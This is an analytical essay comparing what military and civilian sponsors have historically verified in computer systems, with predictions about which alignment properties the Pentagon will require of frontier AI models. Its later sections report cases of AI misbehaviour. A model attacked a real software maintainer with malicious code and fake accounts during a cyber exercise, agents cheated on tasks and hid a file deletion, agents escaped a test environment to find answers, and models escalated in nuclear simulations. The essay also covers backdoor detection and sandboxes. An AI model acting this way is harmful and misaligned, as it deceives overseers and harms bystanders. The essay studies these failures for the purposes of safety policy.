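The president's memorandum demands steerability and controllability, which are alignment properties. These properties don't determine which objectives are acceptable. A model that faithfully pursued an unlawful objective would still be steerable. The memorandum addresses that danger separately by requiring that AI operate within the law and holding commanders accountable. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, dismisses these legal commitments as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential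 Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Trump also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum and its accompanying guidance, which had prohibited agencies from taking people out of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A classified annex was due to follow, so the published text may not be the whole policy.

Neither the strategy nor the June memorandum mentions In the Moment or ASIMOV, the DARPA programmes that came closest to measuring how an AI system makes ethical decisions.

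### The Senate's draft

Congress may put some requirements into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) gives the fullest account of the draft's AI provisions. Most of these provisions came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI.

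The draft would turn the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into specific requirements:

- Operators can supervise the system, and can intervene or stop it.
- A fail-safe lets people take manual control.
- Operators receive enough data to monitor what the system is doing.
- The system keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- A central repository collects reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
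- Nobody may use AI for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

It would also make the senior review of autonomous weapons a legal requirement, so the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the draft also specifies prohibited uses and testing requirements.

This is the most detailed list of controllability requirements in any of these texts, and several items would be hard to satisfy more than nominally. A stop button is of little use to a crew that has no time to press it. A neural network has no explicit rules to record, and a model's written explanation of its choice may not describe what produced that choice. The repository might be the most valuable item, because it would gather evidence from real use. But someone would have to act on the reports in time, which the Army failed to do with Israel's data on the Patriot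 clock.

The nuclear ban covers the decision to launch but not the choice of targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to include. Based on the text quoted by the Arms Control Association, the ban also would not cover warning systems, such as the one that produced the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

The draft's prospects are unclear. The committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. On 14 July a Senate motion to begin debate failed, with 50 votes in favor and 46 against, because it needed 60 to pass. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) attributes the defeat to the war with Iran, not to the bill's AI provisions.

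The House passed its own version 216–212 that month, as Williams reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026). An early draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a programme for reporting AI incidents, so both chambers have considered some form of one. The draft also included a "Rapid Deployment Framework" for AI models, which is closer to Hegseth's strategy. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the Senate version by its bill number, and in early December the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* listed no compromise between the chambers. Congress usually finishes the act in December, and negotiators often drop provisions that only one chamber wants.

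### Who would do the testing

The Senate's draft would require the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to ensure that autonomous systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Congress created the office in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge weapons they were eager to buy. The director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. By law, a major weapon programme cannot go into full production until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works when ordinary troops use it.

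A frontier model that the Pentagon obtains through a prototype contract is not a major weapon programme, so that law probably does not apply to it. The Senate's draft would extend the office's duties to more AI systems, but the office is shrinking. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff by about half, to 46. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress approved both the draft and the request, the office would have to test more kinds of system, against enemies who adapt, with about a third of the money.

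## What the cases share, and what other sponsors verified

The evidence that American military sponsors have accepted since 1943 ranges from a log of dead vacuum tubes to a machine-checked proof.

| Case | Property demanded | Who demanded it | Evidence accepted | Left unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC and SAGE | The machine keeps running | Army, then Air Force | Records of stoppages and routine checks | Program errors, jamming, attack |
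| Nuclear weapons | They detonate when ordered and never otherwise | President Kennedy (locks), Defense Secretary's office (accident limits) | Tests of parts, and an argument that safety devices fail independently | Whether an authorised order is wise or lawful |
| Time-sharing computers | No user obtains data above their clearance | Air Force and NSA | Design proofs, mostly unfinished | Most of the code, covert channels, altered data |
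| Orange Book | The same secrecy rules, in products on general sale | Pentagon's evaluation centre | Design proof for the top class | Code proof, altered data, crashes |
| Missile defence | It stops incoming missiles | President Reagan, Army | Simulations and test-range shots | Unfamiliar targets, long running times |
| Operators | Crews handle a heavy load and rely on automation | Air Force, Navy, DARPA | Exercises and simulators | How often crews in service catch the machine's mistakes |
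| HACMS | No remote attacker takes over a vehicle | DARPA | Code proof for the kernel, and six-week attacks | Whether authorised commands are right |
| Systems that learn | Users trust the system, and it withstands attack | DARPA | User studies, trial attacks, benchmark scores | Whether the trust is deserved |
| Frontier models | Available for any lawful use, with no supplier able to switch them off | Defense Secretary Hegseth, President Trump | Contract terms and speed of deployment | How often they make serious mistakes, and which orders they should refuse |

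Two gaps recur in the last column. Sponsors had little evidence about how a machine would behave once conditions changed, as they did for Patriot in Saudi Arabia. They also rarely checked whether an instruction should be carried out.

Neither gap is obviously specific to military systems. An ordinary door lock, for example, also opens for a burglar who knows the code. To find out how much the sponsor mattered, we need to compare these cases with what other sponsors verified. Forman and Kevles had no such comparison when they debated whether military money had diverted physics.

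### Britain: VIPER and Defence Standard 00-55

Britain's Ministry of Defence is the most useful comparison because it is also a military sponsor, and in the 1980s it wanted proof of safety. Its laboratory at Malvern designed the VIPER microprocessor. According to Brock and Hunt's *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991), the ministry had grown increasingly concerned that computer errors had killed people and would kill more. The project's leader, Kershaw, wrote in *The VIPER Microprocessor* (1987) that computers could in principle prevent many accidents in aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, but were not yet reliable enough to be put in charge of human lives.

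The designers described VIPER at four levels of detail, from a specification of what each instruction does down to the individual logic gates. A full proof would show that each level correctly carries out the one above it. According to *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), one of the designers proved the first link with pencil and paper in three weeks. Avra Cohn of Cambridge University then spent six months getting a computer to check it, in more than a million steps. She completed a partial proof for the next level down, in over seven million steps, and stopped in May 1988 because finishing would have taken much more work.

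By then VIPER was on the market. A small firm called Charter Technologies sold tools for it under licence, and the technical press reported that mathematicians had proved the chip free of design faults. A defence minister told Parliament that he expected to see the chip in critical military equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988).

Brock and Hunt, who reviewed the work for NASA, concluded that the evidence did not support the claim of proof. They also found a gap in the specification. VIPER's designers had made the chip halt when something went wrong, for example when the memory took too long to respond. But the top-level specification did not represent time, so it left this behaviour out, and even a complete proof would not have covered one of the chip's main safety features.

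Charter sued the ministry in January 1991 and went bankrupt before the case reached a hearing. That May the ministry defended VIPER in Parliament, saying that the dispute was among "theoreticians", that nobody had found an error in the design, and that none of its own safety-critical systems used the chip (Hansard, 1991). Customers had mostly preferred familiar processors with known bugs to a slow new one that needed new software. Government policy prevented the ministry from requiring its contractors to use VIPER.

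The ministry could still tell contractors what evidence to produce. In May 1989 it published a draft of Defence Standard 00-55, which required formal specification and formal verification of safety-critical software. Jones and Thomas (2020) report in *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* that several defence companies tried to get the draft withdrawn. The ministry issued it in April 1991 as an interim standard that allowed exceptions, and applied it to SHOLIS, a system that helps crews land helicopters on ships. The full standard of 1997 kept the requirement.

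In 2005 the ministry declared 00-55 obsolete. Its replacement, a new issue of Defence Standard 00-56, let suppliers choose their methods as long as they presented a *safety case*, an explicit argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. Hamilton (2005), in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, explains that this gave suppliers more flexibility, especially if they used off-the-shelf components. A company that buys a commercial operating system usually cannot produce a formal specification for it, let alone a proof.

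Rules like 00-55 also faced a scientific objection. In *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, Fenton and Neil complained that many software standards recommended or required techniques that nobody had shown to be effective. The criticism was fair in the 1990s, when SHOLIS was one of the first serious attempts to prove a sizeable system.

The flexible approach also had problems. *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (Jolliffe, 2014) says that 00-56 never gave suppliers adequate guidance on software, and that 00-55, though obsolete, remained one of the ministry's most downloaded standards. The ministry decided to reissue 00-55, and the new version recommends civil standards, including the one for airliners.

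### Airliners, a reactor and a driverless train

Aviation regulators accept DO-178, first published in 1982, as a way of showing that airborne software is fit to fly. Developers grade each piece of software by the worst effect its failure could have, from level A (a crash) to level E (no effect on safety). At level A, they must trace every requirement to code and tests, and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are carrying weight and turning, and the pilot has pulled a lever. Four tests are enough, one with all three conditions true and three with a different condition false each time. Ten such conditions need 11 tests, instead of one for each of the 1,024 possible combinations.

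DO-178 sets requirements for the developers' work because nobody could measure the failure rate that regulators want, which is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The reasoning behind the AGREE tests implies that demonstrating this rate would take 2.3 billion hours without a failure, or about 260 years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. However, good procedure is only indirect evidence of good software. The National Academies' *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) found that developers of dependable systems generally used the same underlying methods as other developers but did more reviews, paperwork and testing. Since 2011 a supplement to DO-178 has allowed proof to replace some tests, and Airbus uses the verified compiler CompCert.

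A civil regulator went further with Sizewell B, the first British nuclear reactor whose main protection system ran on software. The American company Westinghouse had written about 100,000 lines of code without a formal specification, but the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate decided that the software needed formal verification. Jones and Thomas report that analysts had to translate the design documents into mathematics by hand. The verification was only partial, yet it lasted from 1989 to 1993, involved more than 80 people at its peak and cost £7 million, or about £70 a line.

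The Paris transport operator RATP wanted proof for the software on Métro line 14, which opened in 1998 with driverless trains. No driver could brake if the software wrongly reported that the track ahead was clear. The developers used the B method, devised by Jean-Raymond Abrial, in which engineers start with an abstract statement of what must always hold and add detail in stages. At each stage they prove that the new version still satisfies the previous one, until a tool can translate it into code. They produced about 86,000 lines of safety-critical code this way and reported that later testing found no errors in it. RATP already had verified train-protection software on the city's RER lines, where it had entered service in 1989.

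### Intel and Amazon

No regulator made Intel verify its processors. In 1994 users learned that the Pentium sometimes divided incorrectly. The chip divided using a lookup table, and Intel said that a faulty script had left out five entries. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) examines the circuitry and finds 16 missing entries, five of which cause wrong answers. It traces all 16 to a mathematical mistake in the definition of the table.

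Intel at first called this "an extremely minor technical problem", and for an individual user it was. The company estimated that about one random division in nine billion would give a wrong result. Someone who did 1,000 divisions a day would get an error about once every 25,000 years, but a million such users would together get one every nine days. After weeks of bad publicity, Intel offered to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

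Intel then used formal verification extensively, including on the arithmetic unit of the Pentium 4. In the talk *Intel's Successes with Formal Methods*, Intel engineer Harrison (2003) explained the company's interest by pointing to the cost of the 1994 error. He said a similar error might by then cost even more, because new chips reached mass production faster.

Amazon had different reasons for verifying the authorisation engine in its cloud business. Customers rent computers and storage on shared machines, and the engine checks every request against the rules that each customer has set. It handles more than a billion requests a second, so a mistake in one request out of a trillion would occur about every 17 minutes. In early 2024 Amazon replaced the engine with a version whose code had been proved to match a specification.

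The National Academies describe how Amazon's engineers persuaded managers to pay for proof. Its advocates had traditionally said that nothing else gave enough assurance, but they could not quantify the benefit. Amazon's team said that proof would let the company change the engine faster, because a programmer could prove that an optimised version still behaved like the old one. The new engine also turned out to be three times as fast.

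Amazon's engine enforces rules about who may use which data, much like the security kernels of the 1970s, but its customers write the rules. Amazon, a civilian company, paid for the kind of access-control proof that the Pentagon had struggled to get computer makers to sell.

Military and civilian sponsors shared tools, which complicates the comparison between them. The program that analysts used on Sizewell B grew out of research at the Malvern laboratory that the ministry had declassified for civilian safety work. Intel used HOL Light, a relative of the proof checker that Cohn had used on VIPER. Military money may have helped the civilian sponsors prove properties of their systems without determining which properties they proved.

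### Four explanations

Military sponsorship explains the secrecy proofs of the 1970s and 1980s well. Banks, by contrast, wanted to keep records from being altered, and Honeywell added secrecy labels to Multics only after the Air Force asked. But sponsorship does not explain well why proof was used at all, since a chip maker and a metro operator also wanted it. The British case also shows that armed forces do not all want the same property. Four narrower explanations each fit part of the record.

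The sponsor's idea of the enemy helps explain why the Pentagon chose security over other properties, but not why it got good evidence in some cases and poor evidence in others. An organisation that expects spies will look for different faults from one that expects accidents. The NSA assumed that users' programs were hostile, and HACMS began with the fear of remote attackers. But the VIPER, DO-178, line 14 and Intel cases count against this as a general explanation, because their sponsors paid for strong evidence with no attacker in mind. SAGE and missile defence also count against it, because they faced the most dangerous enemy of all, yet their sponsors had the least evidence about what that enemy would do.

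The proofs stop where they do partly because some properties lack a written rule that can be expressed in mathematics. The military's classification rules were nearly ready for a computer, and division has an exact definition, but nobody has an equally exact rule for a lawful target. However, the Orange Book left out bookkeeping rules, though they were also clear and written down. Sponsors can also have a rule written if they want one badly enough. Amazon had no published standard to follow, and HACMS engineers wrote their own contracts for each component.

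Intel's case allows a closer test of whether an agreed rule is enough to prompt verification, because even computer arithmetic once lacked one. MacKenzie cites a compound-interest problem to which four calculators gave four answers, between $293,539 and $334,858. Intel supported the committee that negotiated a common standard, which appeared in 1985. But Intel had not proved its division circuit correct before 1994, so the recall seems to have mattered more than the standard.

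Cost explains why A1 stopped at design proof, and it probably contributed to the retreat from 00-55. It also helps explain Intel's success, since hardware proofs are easier to automate than software proofs. Cost explains much less about which property a sponsor picks. The inspectorate insisted on verifying Sizewell B even after the code was finished, when verification is most expensive. Testing whether operators notice a machine's errors takes only a simulator and some volunteers, yet the Army gave Patriot crews little practice with false alarms.

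Customers may also decline evidence that is inexpensive to produce. The NSA commissioned a small, formally verified system called Tokeneer from the British company Praxis to see whether the methods were practical. The NSA found no faults in the system and told the team that their productivity was the highest it had ever seen, but it ordered no further projects. This account comes from Jones and Thomas, and Thomas co-founded Praxis, so the NSA may have had reasons he did not know about. Thomas also attended a meeting at NATS, which runs Britain's air traffic control, where somebody objected to giving the regulator proofs for a new system for fear that it would then always require such strong evidence.

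The explanation that covers the most cases is that verification depends on who bears the harm of failure. Intel paid for its mistake and then turned to proof. The Pentagon would suffer if its secrets leaked or intruders took over its helicopters, and it paid to prevent both. With DO-178 and Sizewell B, the likely victims were passengers and people living near the plant, who do not commission software, but a regulator acted for them. Nobody with similar authority acts for the passengers of a foreign airliner or the people who live near a target. Congress's independent testing office is the closest equivalent, but its main job is to find out whether weapons work.

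Some cases still do not fit this explanation. The Patriot failures killed American and British service members, so harm to the sponsor's own side was evidently not enough to prompt the right tests when officials did not foresee it. The limits on accidental nuclear explosions protected the public without an outside regulator. An accident would also have been a disaster for the Pentagon, but if political embarrassment counts as harm to the sponsor, the explanation would fit almost any case.

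A change in the law could better test whether it matters who bears the harm when software fails. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* points out that software companies have traditionally not borne all the costs of their flawed products. A commission set up by Congress has recommended making the companies that assemble final products liable for known vulnerabilities they fail to fix. Such a law would move the cost of failure onto the supplier without changing the enemy, the written rules or the cost of proof. If suppliers then verified much more, that would be good evidence that who bears the harm matters.

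## Which alignment properties the military will demand and which it will neglect

Sponsors have mostly verified the properties whose failure would hurt them. If the Pentagon does the same with AI models, it will ask for evidence that they obey authorised users, keep secrets and resist attack, but for much less evidence about how they treat people outside the chain of command.

That forecast is so vague that it could hardly fail, so a stricter version counts a property as *demanded* if, by the end of 2029, a published American law, directive, standard or contract requires it for military use of frontier models and specifies a test that a model can fail. Otherwise the property is *neglected*. The deadline falls almost a year into the next presidency, so the result should not depend on one administration. Research funding alone does not count, so DARPA's In the Moment and ASIMOV programmes do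 not qualify. Outsiders cannot count secret requirements, so some properties may look more neglected than they are.

The percentages below are judgements based on the nine historical cases and on what the Pentagon asked for in 2026. If they are about right, two or three of the eleven predictions should fail, compared with five or six if each were decided by a coin toss.

### Six properties the Pentagon will probably demand

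Some of the newest evidence comes from a research programme called AI Forge. In January 2026, eight frontier AI companies met the AI chiefs of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies and agreed on research problems that matter for national security. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) groups these problems into interpretability (making a model's behaviour understandable to people), control, and resistance to attack.

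| Property | Precedent | Evidence in 2026 | Confidence | What would refute the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to attack and tampering | Tiger teams, HACMS | SABER's red teams, AI Forge | 90% | No rule requires a red team to attack a model before military use |
| Secrecy | Orange Book | AI Forge seeks barriers against leaks between classification levels | 80% | No rule requires a test for such leaks |
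| Independence from the supplier | Government control of nuclear codes | President Trump's June memorandum | 80% | No rule requires a test that a model keeps working without its supplier |
| Controllability | Safety pilots, run-time monitors | June memorandum, Senate draft, AI Forge | 75% | No rule requires a test of stopping or correcting a model during a task |
| Obedience to authorised users | Nuclear locks, HACMS | The Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates" | 65% | No published test limits refusals of lawful requests |
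| Records of decisions | Security logs in class C2 | Senate draft, AI Forge | 65% | No rule requires a check that the records are complete |

The Pentagon clearly wants obedience, but it may never publish a test for obedience, because suppliers who want its business may reduce refusals without a formal requirement.

Armed forces have also resisted keeping records when doing so might have drawbacks for them, as American commanders did with data recorders for the Patriot missile system. AI Forge calls for records detailed enough to trace a failure back through a long series of interactions, which would be a large improvement if the services kept them.

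A controllability test might show only that an agent stops within a second of receiving the command, not whether a tired operator would notice that the agent needed to be stopped. The Army's experience with Patriot suggests that the Pentagon will test the software more thoroughly than it tests the crew.

### Five properties it will probably neglect

| Property | Precedent | Evidence in 2026 | Confidence | What would refute the prediction |
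|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of unlawful orders | Nuclear locks check a code, not whether an order is lawful | The proposed clause did not separate lawful from unlawful requests | 85% | A required test in which a model must decline clearly unlawful orders or refer them to a lawyer |
| Restraint when several systems interact | False missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 | The Senate draft covers launch decisions but apparently not warning systems | 85% | A required test of models against each other in simulated crises |
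| Care for civilians and privacy | The default "enemy" label on the Vincennes | The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits on surveillance | 80% | A maximum rate for mistaking civilians for fighters, or a required privacy test |
| Good conduct when unobserved | Patriot had no endurance test until after Dhahran | AI Forge seeks tests that agents cannot game | 65% | A required comparison of a model's conduct when it does and does not recognise a test |
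| Honesty about uncertainty | Patriot crews learned to trust alarms without knowing how often they were right | AI Forge seeks models that show their own uncertainty | 55% | A required test of whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy |

AI Forge is evidence against the last two predictions. DARPA wants models that recognise the limits of their competence and stop to ask for guidance when the stakes are high. It also acknowledges that capable agents can learn that they are being tested and behave accordingly. Both problems came out of a meeting with the agencies that would use the models, so interest in them extends beyond one programme manager.

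Honesty about uncertainty would also be easy to write into a contract. If a model labels 1,000 vehicles as hostile with 90% confidence, about 900 of them should be hostile. If only 700 are, the model is overconfident and fails. The military might still neglect this property, mainly because DARPA's research reaches the services slowly, as it did after HACMS, and the deadline is only three years away.

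Privacy also appears in AI Forge, which lists protecting "individual and organizational privacy boundaries" among the needs of national security. But its research problem on restricting information flow is about stopping agents from leaking data between classification levels or datasets. Preventing such leaks would not limit what the government may collect about its citizens.

### Hidden goals and the Trojan horse

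A model might pursue one aim during testing and another in use, a problem similar to the one the Pentagon faced with Trojan horses in the 1970s. Two of the explanations for past sponsors' choices give opposite predictions about whether the military will demand checks for such hidden goals. If sponsors guard against harm to themselves, the military should demand these checks, because a hidden goal could ruin an operation. But a hidden goal can also arise by accident in training, and the military may overlook it if sponsors mainly look for faults planted by enemies.

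In 2020, IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began studying the planted kind in a programme called TrojAI. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of software that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing. A saboteur could train it to label anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian, which would let enemy soldiers get past it.

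*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of tests in which government testers trained clean models and models with hidden triggers, and research teams built detectors to tell them apart. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in a network's weights without running the network. It is fast but works much less well on large models. *Trigger inversion* works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs far more computing but was arguably the most successful method as the models grew.

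The best four detectors identified every altered model in one set of language models, where each trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. The testers then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and in the worst case the results were about as good as guessing. An attacker may not need a reliable trigger, because one that works a fifth of the time has about a 99% chance of working at least once in 20 attempts.

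Reese and colleagues describe completely removing a backdoor as an unsolved problem. They also found that clean models can develop accidental backdoors, for example by learning to associate cows with grass. TrojAI did not cover agents, nor did it cover models with more than about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Frontier models are much larger.

TrojAI is strong evidence that American security agencies want protection from sabotage, but much weaker evidence that they will look for goals nobody planted. The testers inserted the triggers themselves, so they knew which models were altered and could score the detectors. If a goal arose by accident, they would not know in advance which models had it. Reese and colleagues leave to future research the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is in a position to do otherwise.

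AI Forge comes closer to the problem, because one of its challenges assumes that an agent's learned goals may differ from its operator's. The challenge is to build *sandboxes*, closed environments that limit what an agent can do. A sandbox could restrain an agent whose goals nobody has identified, much as the security kernel could restrain an undetected Trojan horse. The Pentagon may therefore settle for verifying the sandbox and never require a test of the agent's goals. But a sandbox is of little use when an agent's job is to give advice, because if it lets out a good target recommendation, it will also let out a bad one.

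### Commanders' own reasons for honesty and lawfulness

Armed forces have their own reasons to want honest systems. A commander whose software overstates its confidence may send troops to the wrong place or shoot down friendly aircraft, as happened with Patriot in 2003. This is why the prediction about honesty is close to even odds.

Commanders also have reasons to want lawful conduct, since unlawful killings can expose soldiers to prosecution and drive away a country's allies. The Pentagon can reply that it already relies on lawyers, training and military courts for this, and that a model able to refuse orders creates a new weakness. An enemy who learned what makes the model refuse could provoke refusals, perhaps by marking an ammunition store as a hospital. Having the model refer doubtful orders to a military lawyer would avoid much of this danger, though it would take time. If the prediction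 about unlawful orders fails, it will most likely be because the military requires such referrals.

However, commanders' self-interest is most likely to make them demand fixes for mistakes they find out about. If software reports enemy tanks where there are none, troops sent there will discover the error. But if it labels a farmer as a fighter and a drone kills him, the commander may never learn that the label was wrong.

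### The British incident of July 2026

Civilian tests suggest that neglecting these properties could be dangerous. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's safeguards for general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

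In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had wrongly stated in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether correcting this mistake would stop the attack. On long tasks, an agent works from a summary of what it has done. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

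After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every trial, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section with instructions not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be between about 4% and 30%.

A military test made up of questions would have missed this fault, because Mythos 5 gave the right answers. Testers have to watch what an agent does over a long task, which takes more time and requires a realistic setting.

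The incident also shows a limit to keeping records. Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers use such assistants too. Every clearly invalid reason that Järviniemi and colleagues identified supported the same conclusion. They call this "motivated reasoning" and warn that it makes monitoring harder, because a log would contain a justification for each harmful step. The "scenario fulfillment" aboard the Vincennes was a similar fault.

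The researchers then put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in which the target was again outside the exercise. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried in 32%. The other six tried in 0 to 8%. When Mythos 5 did not go through with an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account.

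Both the high and the low figures are uncertain. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which they were, so it might behave differently on a real network. Newer Claude models attacked much less often but were also more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

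A buyer cannot tell from a low attack rate how a model will act when it detects no sign of a test. The conditions were also closer to military use than to most civilian use. A military cyber unit would probably want the safeguards off and would give an agent long tasks against targets that are hard to separate from their surroundings.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Pentagon has a self-interested reason to care about cheating, since a model that cheats may seem to have a skill it lacks.

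The security company Gray Swan began publishing comparable rates in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

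| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google all signed Pentagon contracts in 2025, though troops may use different versions from those tested. In 100 tasks like Gray Swan's, the best model would cheat about once and the worst about 63 times. Yet both could meet Hegseth's demands for deployment within 30 days and permission for any lawful use.

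A low rate in such tests is not a guarantee either. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

### Simulated crises

Several recent studies put language models in charge of decisions in simulated nuclear crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes the models' reasoning as sophisticated, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. A model that reasons well can still be unsafe in a crisis, since sophisticated reasoning can lead it to strike first.

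*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests whether a model's decision changes when only the language of the scenario changes. In the scenario, two fictional countries compete for a resource and choose a level of pressure from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (launch nuclear weapons). The researchers wrote the first nine rounds, so every model faced the same history and made only the final decision. The rest of the title, "Try Asking It in Japanese", suggests that the language affected that decision.

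In the same study, several of the nine models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. Rewording a request can therefore greatly change the result of a refusal test, which is a problem for any contract that sets a refusal rate.

In this game only one side has nuclear weapons and the other cannot retaliate, so it does not show how two AI systems would react to each other. Testing each system separately could miss the risk that they escalate together. For example, a system that always responds one level above its opponent's last move would stay at 1 and look restrained against an opponent that stays at 0. But two such systems facing each other would climb to level 10 in ten moves.

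In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight simulated countries that interacted with each other. All five models they tested showed some escalation, in patterns that were hard to predict. The Pentagon has also begun to fund research on groups of agents. Govly's *DARPA Solicitation for Decentralized AI Research (DICE Program)* (2026) describes a programme on multi-agent AI that draws on game theory and formal methods, with the stated aims of building systems that scale, adapt and withstand disruption. These aims are useful for a team of friendly agents, but avoiding escalation would also require tests against enemy agents.

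### One buyer among many

The history may be a poor guide because the Pentagon now buys models that companies developed mainly for civilians. Banks, hospitals and software firms want agents that report their uncertainty and do not cheat. If suppliers provide these properties for their civilian customers, the military will get them without asking, and its neglect of them will do little harm.

Some evidence supports this objection. No published Pentagon rule required the low cheating rates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, and a civilian institute investigated Mythos 5. The objection doesn't contradict the predictions, because they concern what the military will require rather than how its models will behave, but it makes them less important if civilian demand is strong enough.

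DARPA justifies AI Forge on the grounds that the market leaves national security problems "underfunded and under-explored". DARPA is recruiting researchers, so it has an interest in this view, but Gray Swan's results partly support it. Civilian demand has produced some agents that hardly ever cheat and others that cheat more than half the time, so a buyer still has to choose between them. Civilian demand is also unlikely to produce much evidence about whether agents would spare bystanders in a battle or avoid escalation between armies. And if a supplier retrains a model for military use, tests of the public version may no longer apply.

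Nine cases are also a small basis for percentages, and several are connected because some of the same people and companies worked on more than one. The explanation based on who bears the harm came from these same cases, so only new cases can test it properly.

If a civilian regulator requires a test of honesty and the Pentagon later copies it, honesty will count as a property the military demands, but the military will not have been the first to demand it. AI Forge will make such cases harder to judge, because DARPA runs it with the National Science Foundation and a civilian standards agency. DARPA plans to revisit the research problems every six months, so the first revision should come around the end of 2026. If later versions turn the work on uncertainty and on tests that agents can game into conditions for buying a model, the two predictions of neglect made with the least confidence will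 be wrong.
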